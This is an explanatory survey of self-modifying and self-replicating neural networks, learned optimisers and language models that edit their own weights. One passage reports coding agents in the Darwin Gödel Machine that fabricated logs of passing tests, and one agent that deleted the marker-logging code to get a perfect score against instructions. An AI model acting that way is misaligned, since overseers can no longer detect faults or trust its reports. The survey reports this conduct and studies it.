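A network whose weights are all zero copies itself perfectly and does nothing else. When Chang and Lipson skipped the training between replacements, the network quickly collapsed to this solution. The quine is unusual because the right answers it must predict are its own weights. The collapse shows the danger that a system judged this way can change the answers instead of getting better at predicting them.

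Giving the network a second task rules out the trivial solution, but the two tasks then conflict. Chang and Lipson trained a quine to copy itself and recognise handwritten digits. It classified 90.41% of new images correctly, while the same network trained only on digits reached 96.33%. As training continued, classification improved but copying got much worse, even though the training objective was a weighted sum of both errors.

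Imperfect copies become a greater problem over several generations. According to *Hypernetworks That Evolve Themselves* (Pedersen, Plantec and colleagues, 2025), the quines lost their ability to do other tasks after some generations of copying. Each copy produces the next one, so an error in its weights can affect later copies. A small deviation that grew by 10% with each copy would be about 117 times as large after 50 generations, while one that shrank by 10% each time would fall to about 0.5% of its original size.

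Randazzo, Versari and Mordvintsev produced the second kind of behaviour in 2021. They trained networks so that a slightly damaged parent would still produce a child close to the undamaged original. To do this, they copied part of the weights exactly and took only the rest from the network's output. But a network that corrects every deviation when it copies itself also erases useful ones. A new trait can last only if it lies in the exactly copied part, or if training taught the network to produce it. Pedersen and colleagues note that Randazzo's networks learned to vary only in ways chosen in advance.

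*Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) argues that a neural-network quine cannot replicate on its own, because outside software trains it and puts the weights it predicts into a new network.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) tested several ways for very small language models to reproduce. In one, the model writes out a program, and running that program trains a new model to write the same text. The model's random errors are the mutations. In the first lineage, which Hintze followed for three generations, 14 or 15 of every 20 offspring were exact copies, and every mutation was fatal because it broke the program. When Hintze added comments to the program, which have no effect when it runs, a model with a small error in a comment passed it on to all 20 of its offspring.

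In another arrangement, the model's weights were the inherited material, and the program they expressed copied and mutated them, so the weights controlled both processes. The lineages broke down, stopped changing, or adapted a little and then stalled. Selection again pushed mutation rates down. Hintze points out that a language model, unlike an organism, can reduce its mutation rate to exactly zero. A model that copies its weight file reproduces without errors and therefore doesn't evolve.

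### Networks that write their offspring's mutations

Pedersen and colleagues avoid the copying problem by having ordinary software copy the parent exactly, so the network generates only the changes. Their design builds on the hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. A graph hypernetwork takes a diagram of the other network's calculations, with one node for each step, and produces weights for each node.

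Their Self-Referential Graph HyperNetwork has two output parts. The deterministic part writes the weights of a policy, the small network that plays the game. The stochastic part writes random changes to the hypernetwork's own weights. One generation works like this:

1. The program copies a parent exactly.
2. The parent processes a diagram of its own structure. For each node, the stochastic part calculates how widely a set of random numbers should vary, and the program draws the numbers.
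3. A fixed random layer expands these numbers into one proposed change for every adjustable weight. The layer never changes, so the network doesn't need to generate new weights for it.
4. The parent also calculates a mutation rate for each node, and the program multiplies the proposed changes by it and adds them to the copy.
5. The deterministic part of the child writes a policy, and the policy's game score becomes the child's fitness.
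6. The program keeps the best networks as the next parents.

For each weight, steps 3 and 4 amount to

child = parent + m·s + 0.001·ε

where s is the proposed change, m is the node's mutation rate, between 0 and 1, and ε is ordinary random noise. The last term guards against the problem that Clune and colleagues found. Even if m falls to zero, the noise still changes the network slightly, so m can rise again later. In most of the experiments, the network also calculated five candidate rates for each node and used the largest, so that all five had to fall before variation stopped. Selection can lower m but cannot remove the noise, which the designers put outside its reach.

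#### Recovering after the controls reverse

Pedersen and colleagues tested the design on CartPole, a simulation in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright. A perfect score is 500 steps. In their version, CartPole-Switch, the two controls swap at generation 600 and swap back at generation 1,000. The population was 30 networks, and in each generation the ten best survived and produced two offspring each.

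Performance collapsed after each swap, but in all ten runs the best networks returned to a perfect score both times, usually within a few generations. Members of the population differed most early in the run and soon after each swap. Nobody had programmed this pattern, and Clune and colleagues' results suggest a reason for it. Mutation can harm a network that performs well, but after a swap nearly every network fails, so large changes do little further harm and a few may work.

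Pedersen and colleagues compared this with five other algorithms, also with populations of 30:

- the evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues
- CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that also learns which directions to search
- a simple genetic algorithm with crossover and a decaying mutation rate
- a genetic algorithm with inherited mutation rates
- GESMR.

All of them learned the original task, but none recovered consistently after both swaps. The first evolution strategy finished with nearly perfect scores only because it kept its original solution throughout, which became correct again when the controls swapped back. GESMR produced far more variation than any other method but still failed to recover reliably, so the amount of variation alone doesn't explain the difference.

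The comparison doesn't establish that self-generated mutations were the cause, though. The other algorithms changed the policy's weights directly, while the new design changed a hypernetwork that generated those weights. One change in a hypernetwork can alter a whole layer of the policy in a coordinated way, which might make it easier to reverse the controls. The comparison did not include a hypernetwork with ordinary random mutations, which would have separated the two explanations.

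The design also recovered quickly in all three runs of a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft whose controls changed in a similar way. That experiment used a population of 300.

On Ant-v5, where a four-legged robot must learn to walk, the task stayed the same. With a population of 150, every run scored above 2,000 within 1,000 generations, out of a possible 4,000 or so. Each run first had to get past a score of about 1,000, which the robot could earn by standing still. After each breakthrough, variation in the population dropped sharply. Pedersen and colleagues interpret this as the search concentrating on a promising solution. It could also be the decline in mutation that Clune and colleagues described, which favors short-term gains over long-term adaptation. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations because the scores were still rising when the runs ended.

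#### The cost of generating mutations

Generating a mutation with a hypernetwork takes far more computation than drawing random numbers, and the amount grows quickly with the size of the policy. The hypernetwork's deterministic part needs enough outputs for the largest layer of the policy. Its stochastic part needs enough for the largest layer of the hypernetwork itself, which is usually the output layer of the deterministic part.

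Suppose that output layer receives 32 numbers and writes a policy layer with 32 × 32 = 1,024 weights. It then needs 32 × 1,024 = 32,768 weights of its own, and the stochastic part has to generate a change for each one. Writing a layer with 4,096 rows and columns, as in a large language model, would require about 537 million weights. Pedersen and colleagues suggest using a fixed random layer here, as they did in the stochastic part. That would make the hypernetwork much smaller, but they have not tested it.

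### Weights that change while the network runs

The networks described so far keep the same weights throughout their lives, and only their offspring change. A self-referential weight matrix changes its own weights while working on a task. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the design in 1993, after suggesting in 1987 that evolution could improve learning procedures as well as solutions. His network had special outputs for choosing and changing one of its own weights, and special inputs for reading a weight's current value. Each of its N² weights had an address, so the network could in principle change anything about itself, but only a little at a time.

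Irie, Schlag and colleagues (2022), in *A Modern Self-Referential Weight Matrix That Learns to Modify Itself*, found a faster way. Their layer has a single matrix W, and each input x triggers four calculations:

```
y, k, q, β = W φ(x)
v̄ = W φ(k)
v  = W φ(q)
W ← W + s(β) · (v − v̄) φ(k)ᵀ
```

The first line produces the layer's ordinary output y, two lists of numbers, k and q, and a learning rate β. The function φ makes the entries of a list positive and scales them to add up to one, and s keeps the learning rate between 0 and 1. The next two lines calculate what W returns for k and for q. The last line changes W so that its response to k moves towards its response to q.

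In the simplest case, φ(k) = (0, 1) selects the second column of W and φ(q) = (1, 0) selects the first. With a learning rate of 0.5, the update moves the second column halfway towards the first. In general, each update is a rank-one matrix, like the perturbations in EGGROLL, so a small set of outputs can change every weight in the layer at once. Because W also produces k, q and β, each update can affect how the next one works.

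Irie and colleagues used gradient descent, rather than this process, to train the starting weights so that the later changes would be useful. In game experiments, the network returned to these weights at the start of every episode, so it did not accumulate improvements from one game to the next.

They trained one network to play six video games and tested it on new levels. The table shows normalised scores, where higher is better.

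| Network | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| Self-modification removed | 27.0 | 15.3 |
| Self-modification, with weights reset every 50 steps | 28.5 | 16.1 |
| One fixed network rewriting part of another | 35.0 | 18.6 |
| Full self-modification | 34.6 | 20.0 |

Removing self-modification, or frequently undoing its effects, lowered the scores. But the network did only slightly better than the design in the third row, where the weights that generate the changes stay fixed. The difference on new levels was smaller than the variation between runs, so most of the benefit seems to come from changing weights during play, not from changing the weights that generate those changes.

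The self-referential network had a clearer advantage when the task changed partway through. Both networks learned to classify handwritten characters from a few examples, then had to switch to photographs without warning. The self-referential network classified 53.3% of the photographs correctly, compared with 50.4% for the other network. In tests with only one kind of image, neither network had a consistent advantage.

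#### Removing the gradient descent

Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2022), in *Eliminating Meta Optimization Through Self-Referential Meta Learning*, explain why self-reference may add so little when gradient descent sets the starting weights. An ordinary recurrent network can hold a copy of another network's weights in its memory and update them there. With enough memory, it can reproduce everything a self-referential network does without changing its own weights. Self-reference is necessary only if nobody trains the starting weights, because any fixed weight would then keep its random initial value.

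Kirsch and Schmidhuber started with random weights and let the network make every change to them, using a version of Irie and colleagues' update. Their method, fitness monotonic execution, keeps a store of past versions of the network. It picks a version, runs it for a while as it modifies itself, and adds the result to the store. Versions with higher average rewards are picked more often.

They first tested the network on a choice between two options, only one of which gave a reward, and it always did. The network learned to choose that option after about 40 rounds of modification and selection, no faster than hill climbing with random noise. When the options swapped at random times, it learned to switch between them, but only if its input included the reward.

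On CartPole, self-modification improved the policy faster than hill climbing with tuned noise. Kirsch and Schmidhuber take this as a sign that selection favoured networks that were better at modifying themselves, not just better at balancing the pole. But self-generated changes are also structured differently from independent noise on every weight, and that alone might have helped. The experiment covered one small task with five runs, and the resulting policy kept the pole up for only about 100 steps.

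Work on self-referential networks has continued, but most research on self-improvement now involves language models that revise their own instructions, tools or weights. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Schmidhuber co-wrote, attributes this shift to the size of the search space. Raw weights can be changed in a vast number of ways, most of which have no obvious meaning. Language narrows the search to changes that a model can describe and reason about. The survey also places self-referential networks in the same tradition as Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help.

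### Optimisers trained by evolution

An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Engineers usually design this rule by hand, as they did with the widely used Adam, but a learned optimiser replaces it with a small neural network. This network changes the weights of another network rather than its own, though it could become self-improving if it were used to train a better version of itself.

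Metz, Harrison and colleagues (2022) used an evolution strategy to train VeLO, a learned optimiser, on a very large scale. VeLO receives the gradients of the network it is training and information such as the current loss and how much of the run has passed. For each matrix of weights, a recurrent network with 512 units generates the weights of a tiny network with four units per layer. The tiny network then calculates the change to each weight in that matrix.

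Each perturbed version of VeLO was scored by using it to train an entire network and measuring the final loss. Metz and colleagues chose evolution because the outcome of a training run can be extremely sensitive to small changes in the optimiser. This sensitivity makes gradients unstable when they are backpropagated through thousands of steps, whereas an evolution strategy averages over nearby versions of the optimiser. Training VeLO took around four weeks and used about 4,000 processor-months on Google's AI chips.

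Metz and colleagues tested VeLO on 83 small training tasks against Adam with a tuned learning rate. Adam needed more steps on every task to reach the loss that VeLO reached in 10,000 steps. It needed over four times as many on about half of the tasks and over 16 times as many on 14%. But VeLO became unreliable after 200,000 steps, needed about twice as much memory as Adam, and sometimes did badly on types of network missing from its training. *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?* (2023) adds that a user must tell VeLO the total number of steps in advance, although Metz and colleagues had presented it as needing no tuning.

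#### Using an optimiser to train its successor

Metz (2021), in *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, had already shown on a smaller scale that such optimisers can train themselves. A population of them started with random weights and trained without a hand-designed optimiser. They improved slowly at first, then faster as they became better at training themselves. Recursive self-improvement requires this kind of feedback, but the optimisers did not control the whole process, because another program compared them and steered the training towards the better ones.

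In a more demanding test, Metz and colleagues used VeLO in place of the usual optimiser to train a new network with the same design as VeLO, on a cluster of about 4,000 machines. The loss fell at first, and the new optimiser matched tuned Adam on more than half of the test tasks, but training diverged after about 500 updates.

VeLO's training had included some tasks in which it trained other learned optimisers, but Metz and colleagues concluded that training a copy of itself was still too different from what it had learned. Noise may also have contributed, since in a smaller experiment with the same design, averaging each update over four times as many tasks made training much more stable. VeLO trained an older, simpler type of learned optimiser for three days without diverging, but the result was no better than tuned Adam. Metz and colleagues described self-improving optimisers as "currently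 out of reach".

Learned optimisers have since become more practical. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes one that was trained on four small image tasks and outperformed well-tuned AdamW, a variant of Adam, on much larger vision and language models. The hand-designed optimiser Muon still reached the lowest loss on the largest of these, a language model with 1.3 billion weights. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes another that reached a lower loss than VeLO on a small language model in the same training time. It also matched Adam on a larger language model, where it updated 85 million weights and Adam updated the remaining layers. That is about 10,000 times as many weights as in any network used to train the optimiser. Both papers use their optimisers to train other networks, and neither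 repeats the attempt to use VeLO to train its own successor.

### Selection and the standard of success

None of these designs moves the whole loop into the network.

| Design | What the network supplies | What selects | Standard of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited mutation rate | Size of its mutations | A fixed selection rule | Task score |
| Quine with a second task | Predictions of its own weights | A training algorithm | Copying and classification errors |
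| Self-Referential Graph HyperNetwork | Mutations and their size | A program that keeps the best third | Game score |
| Irie and colleagues' network | Weight changes during a task | Gradient descent on the starting weights | Prediction error or game reward |
| Fitness monotonic execution | All weight changes | A rule that runs better versions more often | Average reward |
| VeLO | Changes to another network's weights | An evolution strategy | Final training loss |

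Fitness monotonic execution leaves the least outside the network. Kirsch and Schmidhuber leave open whether their selection rule counts as a minimal optimiser, but it still determines which changes survive, using a reward that the network did not set. If every version ran equally often, nothing would favour useful changes over harmful ones.

Keeping the standard outside the system doesn't guarantee that each change meets it. Pedersen and colleagues' program tests every child before it can become a parent. Irie and colleagues use a training score to shape their network's starting weights, but no outside test accepts or rejects the individual updates the network makes once it is in use. They warn that nothing guarantees these changes will preserve the training objective over a long period.

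## Edits chosen by a reasoning model instead of by chance

A random-number generator produces changes without any information about the network, whereas a language model that can run code can load the network's weights, run the network on a few problems, guess what is going wrong and write an edit to fix it. Whether the edit stays can still depend on a test on practice problems, which serves the same purpose as selection in evolution. In November 2026 several groups of researchers tried this on language models, and two of the groups had a model edit its own weights.

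### A frontier model repairs a small one

In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the 0.8 billion weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open language model, and asked it to make the model better at mathematics. Astra worked in a Python session where it could read and overwrite the weights but not train the model. In the most successful attempt, it could also request 50 runs of the small model, each on up to hundreds of practice problems.

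The resulting edit changed 131,072 weights in two layers, or 0.016% of the total. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 48.1% on MATH-500, and from 13.8% to 67.1% on GSM8K.

The edit repaired a tendency to loop. In its "thinking" mode, where it reasons at length before answering, Qwen3.5-0.8B often repeats itself until it runs out of tokens, and its developers warn users about this. Before the edit, 93% of its MATH-500 answers hit the limit of 32,768 tokens, and afterwards 33% did. Novaknown's *GPT-6 Astra's 6x Math Gain on Qwen Was a Fix* (2026) cites an independent re-run in which the unedited model scored 44–52% with thinking mode off, so most of the mathematical ability was already there. Maier's *Weight-Space Programming* (2026) cites Gemma 3 270M, a Google model that rarely loops, as a control. Astra could barely improve it, raising its score from 6.8% to at most 7.7%.

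Astra found the cause by writing short pairs of texts, with and without repetition, and comparing the small model's hidden states on them. A hidden state is the list of numbers that a layer passes to the next layer for each token. The difference between the two kinds of text gives a direction u, scaled to length one, and an edit can weaken whatever a layer writes along it:

W ← W − αuuᵀW

Here W is the layer's output matrix, and α is the fraction of the output's component along u to remove. If u = (0.6, 0.8) and the original output is (5, 10), the component along u has length 11. Setting α = 1 changes the output to (−1.6, 1.2), which has no component along u.

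The change has rank one, like a single EGGROLL perturbation, but Astra measured the direction instead of drawing it at random. In a model whose hidden states have 896 numbers, a random direction captures on average only 1/896 of the squared length of any given vector, so removing a random direction would barely change the loops.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* that the edit is a special case of activation steering, an established way to change a model's behaviour by pushing its hidden states along a chosen direction. The prompt had also named looping as a possible problem. Goedecke (2026) argues in *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights* that a competent human researcher would have taken the same steps. These are good objections to calling the method new or superhuman, but they don't count against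 the idea that Astra worked from a hypothesis about the cause, since a researcher would have done that too.

The search was slow and unreliable. *"Like gene editing for neural networks"* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the successful attempt took 158 conversational turns and 20.3 hours, including 4.7 hours waiting out a service outage. Takehi and colleagues made one attempt at each budget, and the one with a budget of 25 runs of the small model reached only 14.1% on MATH-500.

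Gradients can find a similar repair much faster. Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, trained only the weights with the largest gradients, between 140 and 139,750 of them, for two to nine minutes on one processor. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 15.4% to between 39.0% and 45.5%. Training 1,398 weights in random positions gave only 16.3%, so the gain depended heavily on which weights were trained. At the full token limit, Astra's edit still did better, scoring 52.1% in Syed's reproduction, while the gradient edits scored at most 46.7%. Combining the two kinds of edit gave 62.2%. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) cites another analysis in which a linear-program solver, a standard optimisation tool, found a comparable edit that changes far fewer weights.

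### How far random edits get

A higher score alone doesn't show that the editor understood anything, because, as *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) points out, an edit that improves a benchmark may come from search. Ling, Zhong and colleagues ran the control experiment on the same Qwen model in *Self-WSP* (2026). For each of two problem sets, they drew 352 random edits, such as setting a block of weights to zero or multiplying it by a number. They applied each edit to the original model and scored the edited model on 128 problems.

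On GSM8K, 24 of the edited models scored above the normal range for unedited runs and 78 scored below it. The top 5% of unedited runs fall above that range, so about 18 of 352 edits would score above it by chance even if they had no effect. A few random edits did help. The best multiplied 4,096 weights by −2 and raised test accuracy from about 12% to 22.3%. A search that accumulated random edits reached 32.8%.

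Takehi and colleagues had also published a simpler edit by Astra that sets 256 columns of one matrix to zero. It scored 22.0% in the same evaluation, no better than the best single random edit. Of the two edits, only the one that removes a direction measured in the network's hidden states beat that random edit, with a score of 66.9%.

Ling and colleagues then had Qwen3.5-0.8B edit its own weights. They gave the model a list of 318 tensors (named blocks of weights). It picked one or two, received some of their values and statistics, and wrote an edit in a fixed format. A separate program tested the edit on practice problems and kept it if the model solved enough additional ones. The edited model then proposed the next edit, so edits built on earlier ones. The best runs raised accuracy from 11.8% to 62.2% on GSM8K and from 7.0% to 32.2% on MATH-500. One model gained 17 points on MATH-500 after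 only 16 weights were changed.

The model showed little sign of understanding its edits. It made 62% of them to the first layer when the tensors were listed in layer order, but 2.9% when the list was shuffled. It often used a statistic it had just read as the size of the change. Its entire explanation for one edit was "The cost of one chair is $11," a sentence copied from a practice answer.

The ordered list happened to help. A tensor near the top controls how quickly the first layer discards earlier input, and all 15 of the best models from the ordered runs included a change to it. With the shuffled list, the best self-edited model scored 31.9% on GSM8K, about the same as random search. Self-editing did better on MATH-500, where it reached 17.3%, while random search with the same number of tests found no improvement.

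The same model can stop looping if a direction is removed from its hidden states, if it forgets faster, or if a block of its weights is multiplied by −2. This probably makes looping an unusually easy fault for random search to fix. An improvement that required one particular change would be a better test of whether an edit came from understanding or luck.

### A model that rewrites its own weights

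The larger Qwen3.5 27B did more of the diagnosis that the small model lacked. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave it a Python session with access to its own weights. Each session began with the model's graded answers to 256 practice problems. At every turn the model wrote a short rationale and took one action. It could run code on its weights, answer practice problems, or read its hidden states on chosen texts. It was limited to 20 requests to run itself and 200 code runs.

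The Python session disabled gradients and blocked code that computed them or started an optimiser. It also blocked changes to the input embedding and output layer. Edits that only multiplied a whole tensor by one number were blocked too, because they would act like a change to the randomness of the model's answers. The editor ran on its original weights throughout a session, so a bad edit could not impair its reasoning about the next one.

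#### The paired test and the reserved problems

To test an edit, the edited and unedited models answer the same problems with the same random seeds. For problem i, let dᵢ be the share of answers that the edited model gets right minus the share that the unedited model gets right. The estimated gain over m problems is

δ = (1/m) Σ dᵢ

If the edited model solves a problem in two of two attempts and the unedited model in one of two, that problem contributes a difference of 0.5. Differences in difficulty between problems cancel, much as variation in the data cancels when an evolution strategy tests two networks on the same questions. The test also gives a standard error, which the model can use to check whether a gain might be luck.

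In one early session, the model compared its hidden states between answers that finished and answers that ran out of tokens. It first edited late layers, where the difference was largest, but those edits did poorly in tests. It then edited layer 8, removing 5% of the direction that separated the two kinds of answers. That edit won all three of its tests and raised the score on practice problems by 7.3 points overall. On 490 new problems, with a higher token limit, the gain was 1.1 points.

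Fan and colleagues then added a stricter check. They reserved 300 practice problems that the model could neither read nor use. Before the model submitted an edit, their program tested it once on 256 of these problems, and the model then chose to submit or withdraw it. They report all of the first eight sessions under this rule:

| Session | Edit | Gain on reserved problems | Gain on 490 new problems |
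|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Larger time-step bias in 7 layers | 2.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | One direction changed in layer 63 | 6.6 points | 4.0 points |
| 3, 4, 7 | None kept | – | – |
| 5 | Decay rate changed in one layer | 0.2 points | Withdrawn |
| 6 | Decay rate changed in 9 layers | 0.2 points | Withdrawn |
| 8 | Larger time-step bias in 48 layers | 2.5 points | 6.6 points |

The model ended five of the eight sessions without keeping an edit. In three of them, its own tests had already ruled out every edit, and in the other two, it dropped an edit after the reserved check. The gains from sessions 2 and 8 are statistically significant, but the gain from session 1 is not.

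Session 8 raised accuracy from 57.2% to 63.8% by adding 0.5 to a bias in every linear-attention layer. These layers keep a fixed-size memory of earlier text. According to the model's explanation, the change makes that memory fade faster, so its reasoning gets stuck less often. The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. As with the smaller Qwen model, much of the gain seems to come from finishing more answers.

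#### Eight separate starts

Every session began from the base weights, so session 8 used nothing from session 2, and the experiment doesn't show edits building on edits. The sessions differed only in their random seeds, and three edits of different quality will arrive in order from worst to best one time in six by chance. Chance could therefore explain why Fan and colleagues saw the accuracy of "the model in use" only rise as each submitted edit replaced the previous one.

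The procedure also did not ensure that a new edit was better than the one it replaced, because the program compared each edit only with the unedited model. Session 2's edit had a larger gain than session 8's on the reserved problems, but session 8's did better in the final evaluation. Choosing the edit with the largest gain on the reserved problems would therefore have kept session 2's and rejected session 8's. The rankings may have differed because the check on the reserved problems had a limit of 4,096 tokens and the final evaluation had a limit of 16,384.

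#### Repairing a damaged copy

Fan and colleagues also gave the 27B model a damaged copy of itself. They had overwritten eight rows of one matrix in layer 30 with noise 200 times the usual spread of the matrix's weights, and the copy then solved none of 200 test problems. The undamaged model did the reasoning, but all the weights and test results it received came from the copy, and it was told only that some values were corrupt.

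After several failed guesses, the model compared the largest weight in each output matrix with the median one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged matrix and no higher than about 162 in any other. The model clipped extreme weights in that matrix and in 19 others. Accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. The repair also raised accuracy from 7.3% to 70.2% on six sets of image problems that the model had not seen during the session.

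The model identified the fault correctly but clipped more than the damaged matrix. Clipping only that matrix would have given 55.0% accuracy. The fault was easy to spot once the model computed the right statistic. Noise at 20 or 60 times the usual spread hardly affected accuracy, so Fan and colleagues had to use extreme values to break the copy. Subtler damage spread over many matrices would be a harder test.

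#### Why the smaller models broke

The 2B model in the same family made no edit, because nearly all its code failed. The 4B and 9B models added random noise to their weights. In all 17 of the 4B model's paired tests, the unedited version solved 40–50% of the problems and the edited version solved none. The 4B model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9B model tested its edits only on problems it already failed, so these tests could not reveal any loss of accuracy. It submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy on new problems from 47.5% to 0%.

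Random noise does not always destroy a model. The first noise edits by the 4B and 9B models used a scale of 0.01, ten times the scale Dailey and colleagues used to improve a model of similar size by evolution. The two models also applied the noise directly instead of averaging many perturbations into one small step, so their edits had no diagnosis to guide them and lacked the safeguards of a blind search.

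Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability to rewrite oneself emerges with scale. The repair task supports this conclusion, since all four model sizes tried it at the same token limit and only the 27B model succeeded. But each smaller model had just one complete session on a damaged copy and one on its own weights. The evidence from the models' edits to their own weights is even weaker, because the 27B model also withdrew its edit at the shared token limit. Its successful edits came in sessions that had a lower token limit but allowed more tests, and the smaller models had no such sessions. Ling and colleagues got large gains from a model with only 0.8 billion weights by restricting the format of its edits and letting a program decide which to keep, so even a model that is poor at proposing edits can make progress with that support.

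### Language models that mutate code

A language model can read code more easily than it can read weights, and evolutionary search over programs takes advantage of this. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) describes a system that starts from a program in which a person has marked the parts that may change. The person also writes an evaluator that scores any version. In each round, the system puts some earlier programs and their scores into a prompt, and Gemini language models propose changes to the code. The evaluator runs the result, and the system stores promising programs in a database that it uses to build later prompts.

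AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best earlier method needed 49. It also sped up part of the software that trains Gemini, which reduced total training time by about 1%. Language models may also solve the problem with crossover, because a model that sees two parent programs can combine parts according to what they do, whereas crossover on weight vectors combines them by position.

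*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of search to a coding agent, the software that lets a language model open files, edit them and run tests. The agent rewrites its own code. The original Gödel machine required a proof that a change was an improvement, but this system uses tests on programming benchmarks instead.

The search keeps an archive that starts with one agent. It favors parents that score well and have few children so far, but any agent in the archive can be chosen. A language model examines the parent's failures and suggests an improvement, and the parent changes its own code to produce a child. If the child runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive even if it scores below its parent, so a weak agent can become the ancestor of a strong one.

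Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. The gains came from better editing tools and ways of working, such as making several attempts and choosing among them. The weights of the underlying language models stayed frozen, so later agents could only make better use of the models' existing abilities.

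Zhang, Hu and colleagues also document an agent that gamed its evaluation. Some agents invented the output of tools they had never run, such as a log of passing tests, and then treated it as real. The researchers asked the system to reduce this behaviour and scored agents with a function that looked for special markers in the logs. One agent got a perfect score by removing the code that logged the markers, even though it had been instructed not to change them. The function could then no longer detect the invented output, but the underlying problem remained.

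Random mutation can also break a detector, but a proposer that can read code may find such a change much sooner. File access was open in Fan and colleagues' first sessions, so they checked all 573 code runs and found that none had opened a weight file, a damage record or a test problem. They sealed the later sessions.

In more recent systems, the proposer no longer stays frozen. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, in *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (2026), train the language model by reinforcement learning during the search, using the scores of its attempts at the problem it is solving. This changes the proposer's weights by gradient descent rather than by evolution. Their system wrote programs for graphics processors that ran up to twice as fast as the best earlier ones.

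### Blind and chosen changes compared

A good proposer should need fewer candidates, and in code search the number has fallen sharply. FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, used millions of language-model samples, while AlphaEvolve needs thousands. ShinkaEvolve, a 2025 system from Sakana AI, improved on the best known packing of 26 circles in a square after about 150 samples. Stronger language models and better ways of choosing parents both contributed, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the proposer's understanding.

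The figures for weights are harder to compare:

| Search | Amount of testing | Size of change | Share that helped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, Dailey and colleagues | 30 networks per generation | All weights | A fair share early, none late |
| Single random edits, Ling and colleagues | 352 edits on GSM8K | Up to millions of weights | 7% above the range of chance |
| 0.8B model editing itself, Ling and colleagues | About 3,600 valid edits | At most 0.2% of weights in the best models | 12% kept |
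| 27B model editing itself, Fan and colleagues | 139 requests to run the model | A few tensors, or one bias in 48 layers | 2 of 8 sessions gave a significant gain |
| Astra editing the 0.8B model, Takehi and colleagues | 50 requests to run the model | 0.016% of weights | – |

The 0.8B model made 11,580 proposals, of which 69% were invalid, mostly because they repeated an earlier edit or rescaled a whole tensor. Only about one proposal in 27 was kept, so the 12% is not a success rate. With the shuffled list, more than 40% of the rounds that kept an edit lowered accuracy on a separate set of problems. Each request by Astra or the 27B model could cover many answers, so 50 requests are far more than 50 tests of one problem.

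An evolution strategy can make progress even when every candidate is worse than the original, but an editor that keeps or rejects whole edits needs at least one edit that works. However, the 27B model could use a failed test as evidence of where the fault was, as it did when it moved from the late layers to layer 8.

Chosen edits can also be very small, though their size partly depends on what the test requires. In *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, Skianis and Likas (2026) gave four frontier models 16 examples of a simple task, such as naming a country's capital, and asked them to edit a small model's weights so that it could do the task. Claude Fable 5.1's edits changed a median of 8,512 weights and reached 88.5% accuracy in completed runs, about the same as fine-tuning by gradient descent.

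When Skianis and Likas rephrased the tasks as questions and answers, accuracy fell to 13%, compared with 48% for a fine-tuned model whose update was also limited to a rank-one change. In another experiment, they told the editor in advance that its edits would be scored on four wordings. Average accuracy across the wordings rose from 32% to 78%, and the median edit grew to about 8.7 million weights.

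## Whether evolutionary gains build on themselves

A system can improve many times without getting better at improving. The Darwin Gödel Machine, unlike Fan and colleagues' model, builds on its earlier changes, but its later gains could still come from better starting agents, more attempts or luck. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI: A Survey* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test that separates these explanations. It gives an early improver and a later one the same starting system and the same amount of computation, and compares how much each improves that system.

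### Swapping the improvers

Write g(s, I) for the average gain when improver I works on system s with a fixed budget. The later improver is better, at least on that system, if

g(s, I_later) > g(s, I_earlier)

An ordinary run cannot show whether evolutionary gains build on themselves, because it pairs the first improver with the first system and the tenth improver with the tenth system, and never tries the tenth improver on the first system. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, call this missing comparison a swap test and use a small example to show why it is needed. Suppose any improver gains 0.1 from system A and 0.8 from system B. A run that moves from A to B then shows gains growing eightfold, although the improver has not changed. A better improver can also make smaller gains because the system is close to its ceiling.

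Lucky scores can also look like progress. Chen, Zhu and Zheng calculate what happens if a program scores 99 worthless proposals on a noisy test and accepts each one that beats the best score so far. On average, it accepts 4.2 of them, and the final score is 2.5 standard deviations of the noise above the first. The swap test therefore needs a final evaluation on tasks not used for selection. It also needs equal computation, which equal numbers of generations do not guarantee, as *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The later improver should also make a real gain, as *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) requires, because an improver that only does less damage than its predecessor would still win the comparison.

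In ordinary weight evolution, the program that makes the improvements never changes, so we know without testing that it does not get better at making them. A test becomes informative when the network generates its own mutations, but it is then hard to carry out because the same weights may both do the task and produce the mutations.

### What the comparisons found

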